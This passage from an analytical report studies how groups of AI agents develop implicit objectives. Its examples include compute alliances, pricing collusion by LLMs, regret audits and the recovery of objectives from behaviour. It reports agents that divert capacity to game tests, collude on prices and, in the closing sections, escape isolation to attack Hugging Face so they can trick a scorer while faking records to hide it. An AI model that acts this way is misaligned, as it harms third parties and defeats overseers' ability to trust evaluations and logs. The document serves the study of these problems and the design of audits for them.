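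Payoffs may not be the main influence on such agents, though. In groups of three sharing a resource that could serve only one, agents told they were cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, and those told they were optimistic in 89%. A sentence about personality seems to have mattered more than the score, yet people who blame competition and people who trust prices both assume that agents care about the score.

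### An alliance over cheap computing time

Whether a group's behaviour counts as a failure can depend on the objective the designer intended. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three LLM agents shared a GPU. Each had to complete a 6-hour stage and then a 4-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180 and received $500 for finishing the first stage. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

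Agents A, B and C started in that order. In four of six trials, A finished its first stage and then moved C ahead of B, sometimes explaining that it was making an ally. C often returned the favour. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours between them, and B could not afford to finish its job.

Huang and colleagues class this as a monopolisation failure, and it is one for B. But without favours, all three agents would have finished their first stage after 18 hours. That would have left 2 hours at the lower price, too few for a second stage, and a second stage at the higher price would have cost $600, more than any of them had. Nobody would have finished a job, whereas the alliance finished two. When Huang and colleagues charged $80 for each favour, the alliance was weaker and only A finished. An operator should therefore welcome the alliance if the goal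 is to finish as many jobs as possible rather than to give agents equal access.

Another test had a clearer result. Three agents had five rounds to claim the three steps of a project. Each step took four units of time, but one paid 5 and the other two paid 1 each. The prompt included a warning that the project would fail unless the agents claimed every step, but they put off claiming the two lower-paying ones, and the project failed in all three trials.

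Across tests of this kind, Huang and colleagues report that telling agents to be fair or not to collude was often not enough when they still benefited from the behaviour and the rules allowed it. They take this as evidence that self-interested agents settle into harmful equilibria. They did not test whether one function described the agents' moves, so the results only suggest an implicit objective, and with three to six trials per setting the frequencies are uncertain. Market optimists and pessimists can both accept the practical lesson, which is to change the rules as well as the instructions, but they differ on which rules to change. An optimist would auction the cheap hours, while a pessimist would worry that A and C could also collude in the auction.

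### Prices and agents that divert computing power

In the cases so far, the agents' payoffs have been roughly what their designers intended, and the trouble has come from the agents' effects on one another. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents also pursue something their owners don't value. For example, an agent might use computing power to pass tests instead of producing software that works.

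Each agent divides a capacity A into useful work a and diverted capacity b. It maximises

m × (its firm's profit) + f(b),

where f(b) is a score that rises more and more slowly as the agent diverts more. Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, such as an AI incident that disrupts many firms at once, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for this risk.

Prices discourage the agents from diverting more capacity, because useful capacity becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. In Pinter's main illustration, halving useful capacity would make each remaining unit 59% more valuable if the wage stayed fixed. But firms that lose useful capacity also want fewer workers, so the wage falls and the increase becomes 74%.

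If m is fixed and total output is Y, the equilibrium maximises

mY + f(b).

This follows because the agents stop when another unit of useful work adds as much to mY as another unit of diversion adds to f(b). Here mY is the output that people expect to keep, and f(b) is a score that no person wants. The market thus has an exact implicit objective in this case, although Pinter assumes the agents' preferences that produce it. Prices still coordinate the agents as well as a planner would if the planner cared about test scores.

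Shared risk makes the problem worse. When other agents divert more, each firm expects to keep less of its profit, while the score from diversion keeps its full value, so useful work becomes less attractive to every agent. As a result, in the illustration, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents with the same goals can settle into either of two equilibria that survive small disturbances. In one, they divert about 3% of their capacity and the chance of a loss is about 14%. In the other, they divert about 87% and a loss is almost certain.

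Owners may install too much AI capacity because they ignore the risk that their own agents add for everyone else. In Pinter's model with one sector, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off, as long as the feedback from shared risk is not too strong. A second sector can reverse this result. Suppose people want software and devices together, and the software agents divert 61% of their capacity while the device agents divert only 0.25%. If device makers install more capacity, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. The higher price draws some of the software agents' diverted capacity back into useful work.

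In Pinter's example, a small charge on software capacity raises human welfare by 0.029 per unit of charge. The same charge on device capacity lowers welfare by 0.007, because it weakens the device sector, whose growth was restraining the software sector. Charging both sectors raises welfare by 0.022. If every firm checks its agents more closely, useful output grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Moving a little spending from extra capacity to checking still raises welfare in the one-sector model.

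An optimistic reading is that prices discourage misbehaviour even by agents whose goals are partly wrong, but a pessimist could reply that no individual agent or owner pays for the shared risk it creates, and that the same economy can end up in a much worse equilibrium. Much depends on the size of the risk, which nobody has measured. Pinter asked four LLMs for plausible values, and their 12 central estimates implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be at most 1.3% a year. These are the models' guesses, and some of their more adverse scenarios implied a chance above 60%.

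### Agents that compete to expand

A group of agents that starts with the intended goal may still lose it if agents with other goals multiply faster. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this with a farming game. Half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, so they must trade in pairs to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more take over more farms, which inherit their principles. Sending more beer to people therefore slows an agent's growth.

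Suppose first that generous agents give away half of their beer and trade with anyone. Selfish agents grow twice as fast and take over from any starting point. Now suppose the generous agents trade only with one another. If a share u of all agents is selfish, a selfish agent invests u on average, because it can trade only with other selfish agents. A generous one invests ½(1 − u). Generous agents grow faster as long as u is below one third. The average investment is

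u² + ½(1 − u)².

Average investment in expansion is 1/2 when everyone is generous, falls to 1/3 at the tipping point, and rises to 1 when everyone is selfish. Since agents that invest more spread faster, the population always moves towards a higher average. Investment in expansion is therefore the population's implicit objective, which doesn't include the beer that people receive. Restricting trade leaves a second, lower peak in average investment, at which people still get half of the beer.

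That peak is fragile when mutations keep occurring. Selfish agents need only a third of the population to take over, while generous agents need two thirds to recover. In a population of ten with very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that everyone is selfish about 512 times as often as everyone is generous. His remedy is a "pragmatic" type that behaves like a selfish agent when in the minority, and shares beer and excludes others only once it has a large enough majority. Selfish agents then never have an advantage over it. With suitable thresholds and rare mutations, everyone is pragmatic and sharing at least half of the time.

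Chassang also simulated the game with GPT-6 Luna making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each agent had a written list of principles that potential trading partners could read. In every round, 40 farms changed hands, and the agents revised their principles based on recent results. The table gives averages over ten runs for each set of starting principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced |
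|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also trade only with agents that promise to share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also require partners to restrict their own trade in the same way | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic version of these rules | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Sharing declined in all four cases. With the first three sets of principles, it fell to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. The agents rarely decided to become completely selfish. More often, notes about seeds and growth gradually displaced or weakened the principle about people. Chassang suggests that there are many more ways to weaken such a principle than to restore it, an imbalance his simpler model leaves out. The rise in average investment is an exact result in that model, while the LLM simulation is only suggestive evidence that something similar happens when agents can rewrite their principles.

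Under a simple version of the market view, the best of these economies is the one with the highest total output. That is the first, where agents traded most freely and people received the least beer. A pessimist would expect the pressure to expand to prevail eventually, and the steady decline supports this, although refusing to trade with selfish agents slowed it. Chassang notes that this protection works only if agents can observe each other's principles and need each other to produce anything, so it would fail if a few large, self-sufficient agents came to control production.

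## Can the implicit objective be recovered from behaviour?

In most of these cases we can calculate the implicit objective because somebody wrote down the payoffs. People who deploy agents will often know less. They may be able to ask each agent what it would earn from a different choice, or they may have only a log of what the agents did. The less they know, the more functions fit the information they have, and a function that fits well can still be a poor guide to what the agents will do next or to what is good for them.

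### When the observer knows the payoffs

For a game with finitely many choices and known payoffs, finding the nearest potential is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves efficiently. The software computes a value of the potential for each combination of choices so that, whenever one agent changes its choice, the change in the potential matches the change in that agent's payoff to within an error α, with α as small as possible.

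In the earlier two-agent game that mixes a potential game with matching pennies, the smallest possible error is 2. The payoff changes around its loop sum to 8 instead of zero, so at least one of the four steps must have a mismatch of 2 or more.

An error above zero does not necessarily mean that the agents' incentives conflict. In the earlier example of two servers and jobs of different lengths, the smallest error is ½, but a weighted potential fits perfectly. The software can also choose the agents' weights, if the analyst sets a lower limit so that they cannot all shrink to zero. Size is a harder problem, because with ten agents and ten choices each, the programme has ten billion unknowns and 450 billion payoff changes to match.

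### Asking the agents

Chen and Maheshwari developed a method for agents that choose from a continuous range and each know only their own payoff function. The observer considers candidate potentials that are weighted sums of chosen features, such as x, y and xy, and looks for the weights that minimise the worst-case error over every change a single agent could make.

There are infinitely many such changes, but if the family has d coefficients, some list of d + 1 changes is as hard to fit as all of them together. In the two-agent game, a potential built from x, y and xy has three coefficients, and the four steps of the loop are enough to force an error of 2.

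A coordinator sends every agent a list of d + 1 test changes. Each agent keeps its own copy of the candidate potential's coefficients and of a limit on the error. It compares the candidate potential with its own payoffs on the test changes and finds its largest mismatch. If that mismatch exceeds the limit, the agent puts more weight on reducing it. The agent then adjusts its copies and moves them towards those of its neighbours. After many rounds the agents average their coefficients, and the largest remaining mismatch becomes the list's score. The coordinator then searches for a list with a higher score, because the highest-scoring list gives the true minimum error. The agents share coefficients and mismatches but never their payoff functions.

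The proven bound on each score's error shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

On the two-agent game, a systematic search found a potential with an error of 2.07 in 38 seconds, and a simpler random search found one with an error of 2.34 in about 13 seconds. Chen and Maheshwari also tested games in which agents affect each other's incentives unequally. An exact potential requires the effects between each pair of agents to be equal in both directions, and the standard approximation averages the two. With three agents, the new method had an error of 0.369, compared with 0.448 for the standard approximation.

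With 50 agents, the potential had 1,325 coefficients and only the random search was practical. At best, the search cut the error from 33.5 to 31.8, and it improved on the standard approximation in only four of nine configurations. The largest payoff changes in that game are around 100. With an error of 31.8, the best potential found could still get the direction wrong for a move that gains 30. This is a worst-case error, and most moves may fit much better.

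LLM agents' answers also have to describe what drives their behaviour. Some of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested mostly knew which strategy had the higher payoff but didn't play accordingly. A potential fitted to such answers would describe a game that the agents understood but were not playing. Agents might also misreport their payoffs if they expected the result to affect how people treated them.

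### Testing a log of choices

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether a buyer's purchases at different prices fit some utility function. Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, extended the test to groups whose members' purchases affect what the others want. If we assume nothing about these effects, almost any record of purchases passes, because a change in what the others bought could explain any change in an agent's own purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the same reason for testing potential games rather than games in general.

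Deb's test looks for a concave potential, one that curves downwards everywhere like a single hill. Let pₜ be the prices at observation t, xᵢₜ what agent i bought, and Vₜ the potential. Let λᵢₜ be the rate at which the potential would rise if agent i had a little more to spend. The log passes if we can find positive values of V and λ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + Σᵢ λᵢₜ pₜ·(xᵢₛ − xᵢₜ).

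The right-hand side is the height of the potential's tangent at observation t, and a concave function never rises above its tangents. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution.

In one of Deb's examples, adapted here to AI agents, no concave potential fits the log. Two agents each spend 7 a day on computing and storage. On Monday a unit of computing costs 1 and a unit of storage costs 2, and each agent buys 1 of computing and 3 of storage. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and each agent buys 3 of computing and 1 of storage. Each agent's Tuesday purchases would have cost only 5 on Monday, so a concave potential would have to be higher on Monday. By the same reasoning it would also have to be higher on Tuesday, so no such potential exists.

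Now suppose that one agent has 14 to spend and the other has 1. The large agent buys 2 of computing and 6 of storage on Monday, then 6 of computing and 2 of storage on Tuesday. The small agent buys 1 of computing on Monday and 1 of storage on Tuesday. Taken alone, the large agent's choices seem inconsistent, because each day it could have bought the other day's purchases for 10. But the two agents together pass the test, with a potential of 2 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. The small agent could not have afforded its purchases from either day on the other day, which makes it possible for one potential to fit both agents.

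A failed test rules out only concave potentials. Deb showed that a potential of another shape can explain a log like the first one. This matters because many groups, such as the two investors who may both invest or both hold back, have potentials with several peaks.

Passing the test doesn't show whether the potential is good for anyone. Deb's proof constructs a potential from the log and then gives it to every agent as its payoff, which would make the group a team with a shared goal. But as in the prisoners' game, payoff terms that don't affect incentives don't change the log, so the same log also fits a group whose members are ruining one another.

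Researchers have applied tests of this kind to household spending and to possible collusion among oil-producing countries, according to *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014). Real logs contain measurement errors and random choices, which a strict test would count as violations. William Hoiles and Vikram Krishnamurthy developed a statistical version that allows for errors. In it, the observer can also adjust the prices over time to reduce the chance that a group without a concave potential passes the test.

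### Influence or similar tastes

If two friends both smoke, one may have influenced the other, or they may have similar tastes. The same problem arises with two LLM agents that tend to use the same tool. *Identification of Potential Games and Demand Models for Bundles* (Fox and Lazzati, 2012) shows when an observer can separate these explanations using a log of yes-or-no choices from many independent groups.

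The method requires something that changes one agent's payoff without directly affecting the others. Suppose an operator gives one agent a discount on the tool. If a second agent without the discount then uses the tool more often, the first agent must have influenced it, because similar tastes alone would not produce this response.

Fox and Lazzati prove that such data can reveal the agents' payoffs and how their hidden tastes are correlated, under several assumptions. The discounts must vary widely and be unrelated to the hidden tastes. The agents' influence on one another must be symmetric, so Walmart and Kmart must each lose the same amount when the other enters a town. The agents must also choose the global maximum of their potential. Groups of three or more need a further condition, which holds, for example, if one agent saying yes makes the others less inclined to say yes.

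Under these assumptions, the group's choices have exactly the same form as those of one shopper choosing which products to put in a basket. Two agents that encourage each other correspond to two products that are more useful together. The observer therefore could not tell from the log whether it came from several agents or one.

For two agents, Fox and Lazzati can drop the assumptions of symmetry and global maximisation if each agent's yes always encourages the other to say yes, or always discourages it. The observer can then estimate separately how strongly each agent influences the other. An exact potential exists only if the two influences are equal, so the observer can use the data to test whether one exists.

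However, the method can't detect effects on an agent that are the same whatever that agent chooses, and these are the effects that can make an implicit objective harmful. It sets each agent's payoff from saying no to zero, whatever the others do. If a rival's new store hurts a retailer equally whether or not the retailer opens a store of its own, the harm doesn't affect anyone's choice, so it doesn't appear in the estimates.

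### Why equilibrium data are not enough

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) proves that, for suitably described games, an algorithm can find payoffs that would explain a group's behaviour, and that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But many different payoffs explain the same equilibrium. Payoffs that are always zero explain every equilibrium, because no agent could gain by changing its choice.

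Suppose that x is the amount of computing a group uses, and that its implicit objective is either

−(x − 1)² or −10(x − 1)².

Both functions peak at 1, so a group with either objective settles there, and an observer could not tell which one it has only by watching. But if an operator charges t per unit, the first group moves to 1 − t/2 and the second to 1 − t/20. A charge of 1 cuts usage by half in the first group and by 5% in the second. An operator who wanted to halve usage but assumed the wrong function could set the charge ten times too high or too low.

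When each unit of usage carries a charge t, the group stops where one more unit would raise the objective by exactly t, so each charge gives the slope of the objective at one point. An observer who tries many charges can trace the objective over the range of usage those charges produce, but not beyond it.

Charging agents separately can also show whether they have a common objective. If they have an exact potential, a small charge on one agent's choice moves a second agent's choice in the same direction and by the same amount as an equal charge on the second moves the first's. In the earlier duopoly, charging either firm 3 per unit raises the other's output from 4 to 5. In the smooth market with profits xy − 0.05x² and −xy − 0.05y², a charge of 1 per unit of x raises y by 0.99, but a charge of 1 per unit of y lowers x by 0.99. These effects have opposite signs, so this pair has no exact potential.

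### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses interventions to define a collective agent. The definition compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent with a utility function. We change something in the detailed model, such as a member's payoff, and see what the group does. We then translate the change into the simpler model and see what the single agent does. The group counts as one agent if the two results match for every change we consider.

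The main example is actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to accurately predict the reward from each action. Neither part tries to maximise the reward, but if we change the environment, the pair responds as a single reward-maximising agent would.

This definition can be stricter than having a potential. In another of their examples, two agents each receive a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing otherwise. Their shared payoff is an exact potential, but they can get stuck with both choosing option 0, which a single agent controlling both choices would never do. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent if each member makes the best reply to the other, but it does if each chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice.

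To show how well the single-agent model can work, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes. They gain from their own country's pollution and lose from the world total. The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. In equilibrium, country c's pollution is

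q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q,

where Q is the world total. Here α_c measures how much the country gains from polluting and δ_c how much it minds the total, both relative to how quickly its gains diminish.

One observation can't determine both α and δ. Suppose a country emits 2 when the total is 10. This fits either an α of 6 and a δ of 0.1 or an α of 10 and a δ of 0.3. If other countries cut back until the total is 5, the country would emit 2.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

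Jørgensen and colleagues therefore first changed the preferences of citizens in the other countries, as a tax might, and estimated δ from the country's response. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict α from the changes in citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 new interventions. The table compares the network's total errors across the five countries with the total errors from assuming that interventions have no effect.

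| Voting rule | Error if interventions had no effect | Error of the single-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, payments like those Groves described give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and each country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The simpler model assumes an objective of exactly this form, so a good fit was guaranteed in principle. The result for median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen picked at random decides for each country. Each dictator has a consistent goal, but the goal changes with each draw, so a model with one fixed goal per country fails.

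The same two numbers per country also give an implicit objective for all five countries together, which is the weighted potential

Σ_c (α_c q_c − q_c²)/δ_c − Q².

If we added up the countries' utilities with the same weights, the last term would be −5Q². The implicit objective therefore counts the harm from pollution only once, although all five countries suffer it. So we can recover a harmful group objective from behaviour, at least when we know the general form of the members' utilities.

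The simulation contained no AI agents. The definition also assumes that a group reaches equilibrium, so it is of little use for groups that keep cycling. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the definition to debates in which two LLMs argue opposite sides in front of a judge. The judge relies on each debater to expose the other's errors, so debate could fail if the two behaved like a single agent with some other goal.

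### A representative that every member disagrees with

Even a function that predicts a group's total behaviour perfectly can be a bad measure of its members' welfare. In the 1980s Michael Jerison, and also James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, studied groups of buyers whose total purchases are exactly those of one rational buyer, called a representative consumer. They found that the representative consumer can prefer one situation to another when every actual buyer prefers the reverse. Alan Kirman's 1992 criticism of economic models that treat a whole country as one consumer made the problem widely known. The potential in the prisoner's dilemma also ranks one outcome above another that both prisoners prefer, but there the prisoners harm each other directly, while in the buyers' case nobody's purchases affect anyone else.

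Suppose two AI agents always have equal budgets and buy computing time. One has a fixed job that takes up to 10 hours and is worth 9 per hour, so it buys 10 hours if the price is at most 9 and none otherwise. The other is flexible and maximises its hours multiplied by the money it has left, so it spends half its budget on computing. The table compares a low price and small budgets with a high price and large budgets.

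| | Price 1, budget 26 each | Price 16, budget 107 each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-job agent: value of work plus money left | 90 + 16 = 106 | 0 + 107 = 107 |
| Flexible agent: hours × money left | 13 × 13 = 169 | 3.34 × 53.5 ≈ 179 |
| Total budget | 52 | 214 |
| Total budget that would keep the representative consumer equally well off | 52 | 215.9 |

Both agents are better off at the high price. To find the representative consumer's ranking, we raise the price gradually from 1 to 16. With a total budget of y and a price of p, the two agents buy 10 + y/(4p) hours if p is at most 9, and y/(4p) hours above that. To stay equally well off after each small price rise, the representative consumer needs extra money equal to the rise times the hours bought. These increases take the required budget from 52 to about 215.9. The actual budget at the high price is only 214, so the representative consumer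 prefers the low price.

The disagreement arises because the representative consumer's budget is always split equally between the agents. At most prices along the way, this gives the flexible agent more than it needs to stay as well off as at the start. That agent spends half of the excess on computing, which raises total hours and therefore the compensation that the representative consumer seems to need. The effect is small here, and if each agent had a budget of 108, the representative consumer would agree with them. But an operator who used the fitted function to choose between the two situations in the table would pick the one that both agents like less.

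Economists who study families face the same problem, since household data have often contradicted the assumption that a family behaves like one consumer. *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* instead tests whether a group's choices are efficient for members with different preferences. It also describes the group by each member's share of its income, so economists can ask how a change affects each member. This detail matters in the case of the two computing buyers, because nobody could tell from their total purchases alone that both disagree with their representative.

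## Can the implicit objective be audited?

An auditor has to decide whether a deployed system is optimising for something its designers or the public did not want, often using records the system's owner supplies. Pricing software is the best-studied case. Each program optimises for its own seller's profit, yet prices can settle near the level that maximises the sellers' joint profit.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

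*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier for commuters. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. A price cut set off a period of punishment, after which prices gradually recovered. Critics replied that the simulations were not enough to show that such programs systematically learn to collude, and that prices can also end up high because the programs explore too little.

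Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which limits its use by real sellers. LLMs don't, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether they price the same way. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set a price for their own firm in each of 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers could buy from either firm or from neither. At the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge 1.47 and earn 22.29 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each.

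As long as prices are above cost, a single period of this game has an ordinal potential, equal to the product of the two firms' profits divided by the share of customers who buy nothing. When one firm changes its price, the potential changes by the same factor as that firm's profit, and it peaks when both charge 1.47. If both charge 1.92, their profits are half as high again, but the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%, so the potential falls by half. Either firm could then raise its profit for that period to about 41 by cutting its price to 1.66, leaving its rival with about 20. Agents that hold prices near 1.92 are passing up moves that would raise the potential, so joint profit is a better description of what they maximise than the potential is.

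Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was long-run profit. In one prompt, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they suggested trying aggressive options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and profits 28.6. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level.

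In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the average profit was 27.19, only 43% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. The medians were 56% of the way for price and 60% for profit, so a few runs probably had prices so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits.

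The number and variety of sellers also affect prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient LLM agents charged about 22% more than the equilibrium price. The figure was 36% for three agents, 11% for four and 3% for five. When LLM agents competed with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level.

### What replaying a run can show

Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices were high, using an experiment that would be impossible with human managers. They reset their runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the experimenters also erased the agent's other notes,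 which may have affected the result. But the opposite effects are good evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars helped to keep prices up.

Reading the agents' plans would have been less informative, since only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Asking the model was no better, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

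### Testing a seller for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs no access to a program's code or reasoning. The auditor estimates the seller's "calibrated regret", how much more it would have earned per round by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one.

In every round, the seller records the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. From these records the auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at other prices, giving more weight to sales at prices the seller rarely used. If the seller charges 0.50 in one round out of ten, for instance, each sale at 0.50 counts as ten. For each price, the auditor then finds the replacement price that would have added the most profit, and sums these gains to get the seller's regret. Because the auditor may not know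 the seller's production cost, it repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest regret. After adding a margin for sampling error, the auditor passes the seller if the result is at most twice a chosen target.

A simpler test, which compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, can miss collusion. Suppose a seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes the simpler test. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

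A pass shows that the seller's prices were close to the most profitable reply to the market, for some plausible cost and given the information those prices revealed. In terms of the implicit objective, if a single-round potential exists, the seller had few moves left that would raise it. This is a sensible standard for markets, where customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate, but it would be a bad one for many other groups. For example, it would fail two prisoners who stay silent and pass two who both confess, because neither of those who confess has any regret.

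The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the seller uses each at least 1% of the time, and the auditor wants 95% confidence with a target regret of 0.01. The paper's formula guarantees a reliable result with about 170 billion rounds. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) removed the requirement that sellers sometimes try every price, but they still consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

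### How high prices can pass

A seller charging high prices can pass an audit if the auditor is unsure of its costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, higher than the 0.50 and 0.55 of even the most profitable equilibrium. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only 0.003. An auditor who thought that cost plausible would pass the seller, even though nobody had lied about costs. Examining the seller's accounts could narrow the range of plausible costs.

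Even if one seller passes its audit, the market can still have high prices, because a competitor can manipulate a low-regret program into charging them. The competitor would then fail its own audit, however.

Some harmful coordination leaves no trace in any single agent's record. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the winner pays its own bid. If they bid independently, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If they always bid the same amount, the seller receives 1/2 on average, but each bidder's own history looks the same as before. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that no test of one bidder's history can detect this kind of coordination, however much data the auditor has. They also argue that regret audits can miss it when honest bids contain a lot of unexplained variation.

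LLM agents may coordinate like this by accident. Xu and colleagues gave twenty models three prompts each and had them bid on the same orders. After removing the effect of the orders' visible features, they found a correlation of 0.053 between bids from two copies of one model, and almost zero between bids from different models. This link is weak, and comparing bidders with one another may not be enough to identify it in practice, because ordinary pairs of bidders in real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain were often far more strongly correlated. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest counting a market's independent decision-makers. When they grouped 40 bidding identities under the 23 operators behind them, a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled.

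### What the law looks for

American courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find sellers guilty of collusion. High prices are not enough, even if sellers keep them high by anticipating one another's reactions. This is partly because a court can't easily order a firm to ignore how its competitors will respond.

The main case about shared pricing software has centred on data. In 2024 the US Department of Justice alleged that landlords used RealPage's software, which recommends rents, to share confidential information and align their rents. RealPage settled the following year and agreed to stop using competing landlords' current non-public data to recommend rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a federal court had approved a settlement in a separate case brought by renters. The settling companies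 deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court did not decide who was right. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has argued that the Justice Department's settlement does not end their own claims.

California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law covers software that two or more sellers use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York's law forbids residential landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents using recommendations from software that combines data from several landlords.

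These rules mainly concern agreements and shared data, and sometimes intent. High prices alone don't break any of them. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested saw only each other's posted prices, and nobody told them to coordinate, so sellers who used such agents independently could probably charge near-monopoly prices without breaking these rules. A mandatory regret audit, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends, would bring the law closer to judging outcomes while still allowing useful pricing software. Fisher (2025) cites evidence that pricing algorithms can make rents follow market conditions more closely, which can mean lower rents in a downturn.

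### Inferring a motive from logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to work out why.

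The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They concluded that the group mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that this was the reason agents most often gave in their private reasoning for joining the attack. Some agents instead wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing infrastructure that the group could share.

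The agents' circumstances support this conclusion. They had already worked out how to generate correct answers without solving the tasks, so stolen answers would have been little use to them. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers.

It is harder to tell whether the agents were pursuing their own scores or a group goal. Some risked failing their own task, or deliberately ended their run, to gather information for the others. This may not have been a sacrifice, because many had impossible tasks or believed they had already disqualified themselves. If an agent expects to fail whatever it does, its own score gives it no reason to help or to refuse, and a potential built from the agents' scores would be flat.

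The evidence also had serious gaps. OpenAI limited the investigation to certain dates and seven questions, supplied the data and could redact the report, although METR wrote that the report disclosed any redactions important to its conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records the agents under investigation created while testing ways to hide what they did, though those the investigators found were small and easy to notice. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved to test how it would have behaved under different conditions.

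### What an audit would need

To audit a group's implicit objective, an examiner would need complete logs, including messages between agents and the options each agent had. For agents that choose at random, the logs should include the probability of each option, as in the regret audit. The agents should not be able to edit these logs, and the examiner should be able to obtain them without the owner choosing which ones to hand over.

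The examiner would also need saved states and access to the same models to replay decisions and find out what caused them. Fish and colleagues had both, while METR had only the record of what happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to cover whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether their training caused the behaviour.

Replays are most useful if the examiner can change the agents' incentives. In the OpenAI case, an examiner could rerun the test in a sealed copy of the environment and show the agents convincing evidence that only their answers counted. Most should then stop attacking if their aim was to learn about the scorer, but they should continue if they mainly wanted infrastructure.

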